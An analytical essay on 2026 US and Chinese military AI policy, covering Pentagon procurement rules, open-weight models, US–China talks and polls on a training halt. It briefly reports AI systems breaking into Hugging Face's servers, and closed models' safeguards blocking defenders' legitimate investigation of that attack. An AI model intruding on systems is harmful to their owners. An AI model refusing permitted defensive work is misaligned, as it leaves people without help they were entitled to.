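The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models.

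Parity here means parity with the public, because the 30 days start when a company releases a model to everyone. A foreign army with a subscription could follow the same rule. Hegseth complained about models that were "months or years old", and his rule requires newer ones, but not ones that are better than a rival's or that a rival cannot get. He named no task for which the older models were too weak, so the rule is not a standard of sufficiency either.

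The rest of the memo is more competitive. Hegseth described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and wanted to maintain "overmatch", the military term for clear superiority. These demands differ in how much they depend on frontier training.

| What Hegseth asked for | Standard of comparison | Possible under a reciprocal halt? |
|---|---|---|
| The latest public models within 30 days | The department's own older models | Yes, because the last model released remains the latest |
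| Updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt | The enemy's speed | Yes, if better data and software improve the use of existing models |
| Overmatch and "Military AI Dominance" | The rival's overall strength in AI | Only if the lead comes from data, chips or skill |

Hegseth claimed, without giving a measurement, that the United States already led in integrating AI into its forces, and he dated this lead to Trump's first term. He also listed lasting American advantages, including computing power, private investment, skill at developing models, and data from two decades of military operations. A halt to developing new models would remove much of the benefit of that skill, but the American armed forces would still have their data and their experience of using AI.

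The memo's seven leading projects also depend heavily on adoption. One is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours instead of years, and another gives AI tools to three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth told officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. An army could improve on all these measures without a more capable model.

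Hegseth came closest to weighing a lost lead against a danger when he wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He was writing about the use of existing products, so we can't infer how he would weigh a lost lead against a risk of human extinction.

In June, five months after Hegseth's memo, Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". Yet staff in the armed forces and intelligence agencies still had weaker models than the public, and Trump gave these organisations 120 days to revise their purchasing so that this would change. He also told agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to choose technology suited to its intended use, which is closer to a standard of sufficiency.

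Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the June memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of greater caution, because both called for testing. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration had described a race for global dominance and promised to remove regulations that slowed companies down.

Officials can use words such as "dominance" without committing to anything, and such words can help them win money from Congress. The instructions to buyers are better evidence, because officials have to carry them out. But Hegseth and Trump wrote when China was still training new models. Their documents support the view that the United States would not stop training alone, but reveal little about what it would accept if China stopped too.

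### What the armed forces buy and use

The Pentagon has built its staff AI service around closed models. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* in January 2026 that the service, GenAI.mil, offered a version of Google's Gemini and would soon add xAI's Grok. Hegseth promised the world's leading models on every military network. But a subscription costs very little compared with a warship, so these purchases don't show how much the Pentagon would pay for a lead.

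In contract negotiations in February, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth, who had already ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, declared the company a supply-chain risk. As Klare explains, this essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude. Hegseth was evidently willing to lose one of the strongest models to keep control over how his forces used AI.

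The loss was bearable because other American companies sold models of similar quality. Hegseth would have faced a harder choice if Anthropic had been a year ahead of everyone else. The case shows that a military may give up some capability in exchange for control, but it doesn't show how much.

Chinese military researchers have used open-weight models from both countries. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, 2024) described a paper by six researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' main research body. They adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer military questions, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use.

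Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The contractor Scale AI offered them Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for tasks such as planning operations. Both countries could therefore train the same family of public models on their own military data.

By 2025, Chinese military buyers had turned to a domestic model, DeepSeek. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters counted a dozen tenders from Chinese military organisations that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. This is evidence of what military organisations want to buy and what Norinco wants to sell, but not that the systems work in battle.

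These examples are fair evidence that open models are good enough for some military jobs, but weaker evidence that either army would be content with them. A Chinese unit that chose DeepSeek might still choose a better closed model if it could run one itself. American units have more choice, so it would be better evidence if they picked an open model for a job when a stronger closed one was available on the same network.

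### An exclusive window for the military

Hegseth's rule gives the armed forces no period of exclusive access to a new model. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, proposed a way to give them one. Elbaum fears that Chinese companies will use distillation to copy American models before the Pentagon has finished building systems on them.

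He wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside the leading AI companies, where they could learn about important advances months before release. When they found one, the government would negotiate a period of exclusive military use. The National Security Council would provide the legal basis, and an "overmatch premium" would compensate the company for lost sales.

Suppose both armies need a month to install a model. If the rival buys the American model when it comes out, the United States has no lead under Hegseth's rule and a two-month lead with a two-month exclusive window. If the rival doesn't trust the American product and needs four months to make a copy, the American lead is four months under Hegseth's rule and six with the window.

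Elbaum argues that companies release new models every four to six months, so American forces would have the next one by the time a rival had copied the last. This part of his plan depends on continued frontier training, because in a halt the rival would copy the last model and no successor would replace it.

The other half of Elbaum's argument would still hold under a halt. He concedes that access to a frontier model is necessary for an advantage but not sufficient. When models are equally good, he thinks the main difference will be how specific and recent each military's data are for adapting them. An army could keep collecting such data and using them to adapt a public model.

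An executive order of 2 June already gives the government a basis for early access. It set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can submit powerful models for review before release, up to 30 days ahead according to Elbaum. The order is meant to find and fix flaws, and he would also use early access to gain a military lead. He acknowledges that a company could lose customers and staff because of a delay. His biography lists research awards from Google and IBM and recognition as an Amazon Scholar, so he has had links with companies that might receive the premium, though they would also have to delay their releases.

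### The case for open weights

Other American writers put less weight on having the most capable model. Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, argued in Stars and Stripes that the Pentagon needs AI that helps people plan air missions, repair aircraft and predict shortages, rather than AI that wins benchmark tests. He prefers open models for many of these jobs, partly because the armed forces can inspect and adapt them.

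This is close to absolute sufficiency, but McSpadden still values relative advantage. He would keep closed models for the most sensitive intelligence and planning, and he wants American forces to stay ahead of their adversaries. He thinks this lead should come from thousands of companies and military units building on shared models faster than anyone else can.

James Marks, a retired general who once led the Army Intelligence Center, is most concerned with control. In *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, Marks (2026) warned that the developer of a closed model can change it or restrict access overnight, and that no commander would accept such dependence in a weapon. He wrote that defence leaders were already working with suppliers of open-weight models, but named no supplier or contract.

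Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that an open model can run on board a drone or vehicle, which avoids the delay of using a distant data centre. The article also warns that rules against open models would hand leadership in them to other countries, so part of its case is about relative advantage.

These writers cite an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After AI systems from OpenAI broke into its servers in July 2026, the company tried to use leading closed models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, reports that the team took hours, rather than the usual days, to reconstruct the attack from more than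 17,000 recorded events.

For Hugging Face, a good enough model that would do the work was more useful than a stronger one whose safeguards blocked it. The example is less relevant to the Pentagon, which is a large enough customer to demand versions of closed models without those safeguards. It also doesn't show how a stronger model without safeguards would have compared with GLM-5.2.

Cory Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. McSpadden and Marks appear as retired officers, with no stated interest in an AI company. Ondrejka also wants the United States to fund better open models because the best ones now come from China, so he cares about who made a model as well as what it can do.

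None of these writers proposes stopping frontier training, but most of their reasons for using open models would be just as good if it stopped.

### Whether racing brings security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the belief that getting ahead in AI makes a country safer. He criticises what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the policy of removing safety rules to win a race. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow companies down, and the benefits of leading outweigh the dangers of poorly regulated AI, and he rejects all three claims.

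Abiri's evidence on the first comes mainly from Stanford University's AI Index. In a public ranking where users compare answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes the change to falling costs, published research, and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs.

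Elbaum cites the 2026 edition of the same index, which put the lead at 2.7 per cent. On these figures the gap had stopped shrinking by then, though such small differences may mean little. The ranking reflects what users like, and models differ much more clearly in tests of hacking.

Elbaum and Abiri draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Elbaum wants to protect a lead because it is short, while Abiri thinks a short lead is not worth the loss of safety rules. But a government that expects a lead of a few months to be decisive could take Abiri's evidence as a reason never to pause, since it would soon lose that lead.

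Abiri points out that clear regulation can attract investment because companies know what the law requires of them. This argument is of limited use to supporters of a halt, because a government could keep strict safety rules and still train frontier models. If the rules barely slowed development, the government would have less reason to choose between safety and a lead. Abiri's warning about systems that nobody can control applies more directly to a halt.

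### Chinese statements on leadership and openness

Chinese officials speak of both competition and cooperation. In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun told the United Nations Security Council that AI might change how wars are fought and urged countries to "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony", as Abiri records. In 2025, the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. President Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance in AI at a meeting of the party leadership that April.

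Xi emphasises openness when he speaks to other countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he urged them in July to take advantage of open-source AI and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group, which includes India, Russia and Brazil.

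China may sincerely want openness, but openness also suits a country that is behind. If Chinese companies publish models nearly as good as the best American ones, American companies find it harder to charge for theirs, and other governments depend less on the United States. A country that cares only about relative advantage could therefore support open models while it tries to overtake the leader. Xi's appeals would not oblige China to publish a model adapted for its armed forces.

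China's rules are better evidence of its priorities than its speeches are. In 2023, Beijing dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on political content. It was evidently willing to accept some delay for political control, though less than it had first proposed. Abiri finds that China supports general principles of responsible AI but warns against any framework that might contain its progress.

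### Talks between the two governments in autumn 2026

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The announcements differ mainly in terminology, because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Neither announcement mentions a limit on training.

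On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reason is plainly about relative advantage, although he was speaking about American rules, not an agreement that would also bind China.

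Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says both leaders agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

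This understanding is much easier to accept than a halt, because it restricts how armies use AI but leaves each side free to build better models. It is also vague. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might comply with either version. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and added that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

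Trump's position was unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle AI. On the same day, Fox News reported him as saying that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules rather than international ones. That week his administration also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, which is a better guide to its policy than either remark.

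Some Americans asked for much more. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that humanity was unlikely to keep control of an AI a thousand times more capable than people, and that researchers had to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang's company trains such models, so his warning goes against its apparent commercial interest, but the passages VOA quotes contain no commitment to stop training them.

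Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, explains that the talks have stayed modest because the United States has little reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that expose its models' weights. When safety advocates ask for a slowdown, political leaders often reply that losing the race would be disastrous. Chatham House expects a lasting agreement may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for leaders than cooperating.

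China objects to one method of inspection. A treaty that limited chips and computing power might not require inspectors to see the weights, so China's objection doesn't rule out a verified halt. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What surveys can show

Experiments on trade offer some evidence of how ordinary people value relative gains. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim told a national sample of Americans about trade policies and varied who gained and who lost. People valued gains for Americans more than gains for foreigners, and some, especially those who saw trade as a competition between countries, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both.

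In the notation used earlier, such a person has a ψ above zero, but the experiment doesn't measure how far above. Suppose one policy gives each country 10, and another gives the United States 10 and takes 10 from its partner. Anyone with even a slight wish to see the partner lose will choose the second, because Americans gain the same either way. Accepting a smaller American gain in return for a larger foreign loss would show a stronger concern with rank.

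The result may also understate concern about relative gains in military matters, where Grieco expected them to count for more. A rival's weapon may frighten people more than a trade policy that affects jobs. On the other hand, many people fear that AI could destroy both countries, a danger that a trade partner's gain does not pose.

Polls on AI usually find support for caution. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults. A combined 64 per cent thought either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

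Gallup asked a more moderate question in spring 2025, in a survey of about 3,100 American adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible progress with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American leadership in technology, so support for caution also appears in polls that weren't run by campaigners for a halt. But respondents could favour keeping the rules and still expect the United States to stay ahead.

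In June 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 1,000 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording made the careful option more attractive by mentioning keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who cared a great deal about relative advantage could have chosen it for that reason.

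The answers might change if people had to accept a specific loss. In a better experiment, researchers would describe the same halt to everyone but tell some that China would continue, some that China would stop under inspection, and some that China would stop without inspection. The difference between the first two groups would show how much support depends on reciprocity, and the difference between the last two would show how much depends on trust. Researchers could also tell half of each group that public models already meet the armed forces' needs, to see whether that makes people more willing to accept losing the lead.

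Even a clear survey result would describe voters, not governments. Most people have never had to weigh a military lead against other goals, and their answers could change quickly in a crisis with China. Leaders also know things about their own forces that the public doesn't. Broad public support for caution would make it easier for an American president to agree to a halt, but Chinese leaders would have to want one too, and the Senate would have to approve it if it were a treaty.
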